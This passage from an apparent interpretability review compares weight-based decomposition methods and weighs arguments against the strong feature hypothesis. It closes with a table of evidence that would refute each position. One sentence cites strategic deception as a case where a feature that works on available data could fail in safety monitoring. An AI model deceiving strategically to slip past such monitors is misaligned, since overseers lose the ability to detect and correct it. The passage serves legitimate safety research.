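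In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't determine the right decomposition, so they also use activations. Their method, ASPD, ties each subcomponent to one latent of a jointly trained dictionary that reconstructs activations. To compare methods, they asked a language model to spot the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same subcomponent. For one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20, the same as random guessing.

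This is a bad result for VPD on a larger model, although it comes from the developers of a competing method, and Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all of their model's layers together. ASPD's latents also have to add up to the activation, which brings back the assumption that the elephant example casts doubt on.

### The case against a complete list

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith (2024) accepts that models represent many features as directions, but doubts that any list of features could fully describe a model. The strong hypothesis is that such features account for the whole computation and that people can understand each one in isolation. If this is true, researchers could list every feature and check each one for danger.

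Smith gives several reasons for doubt. There may be no natural set of simple concepts, since "dog" could be a basic concept or a compound of breeds. Some variables may, like the counter in a program's loop, have no meaning outside the computation, so the texts that activate them would not explain them. A feature's role can also depend on the circuit it is part of. In small Pythia models, Smith saw latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, although the examples that activated them most suggested something more specific.

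The philosopher Daniel Dennett raises a more fundamental objection. A system can know how a knight moves in chess without containing any representation of the rule, because many circuits and rules of thumb can together produce legal moves. On this view, circuits may be more basic than features, and may only sometimes produce them. This is hard to test, because a failed search for an explicit rule could mean that there is none or that researchers looked in the wrong place.

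Smith works on SAEs and thinks they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. A more pragmatic position is that SAEs are one good tool among others and the right unit depends on the task. Someone who wants to edit a city's country needs a feature that changes nothing else. A compound latent may be good enough to detect texts about elephants, while predicting how a model adds days to a date may require the whole circle. But a unit that works on the available data may fail elsewhere, as in the example of strategic deception, and safety monitoring has to work in new situations.

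### What would count against each position

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Every feature is a single direction | A variable that the model uses but that no rotation divides into independent or mutually exclusive parts |
| Some features are planes or curves | Edits to separate weekdays or axes predict the model's behaviour as well as edits to the whole circle |
| Animals and attributes are both features | The model's weights read only the attributes, or only the animals |
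| True features are visible in the weights | Nobody can tell real latents from made-up ones without a dataset, or equally good decompositions of the weights disagree |
| No list of features is complete | A list that lets people predict the model's output on new inputs with almost no error |
| The right unit depends on the task | One list works best for detecting, editing and predicting |

The weekday circle is evidence against the first position, although its mixture index makes it an imperfect counterexample. Smith's position is the hardest to refute with current methods, because any list that leaves some errors could be unfinished or impossible to finish.
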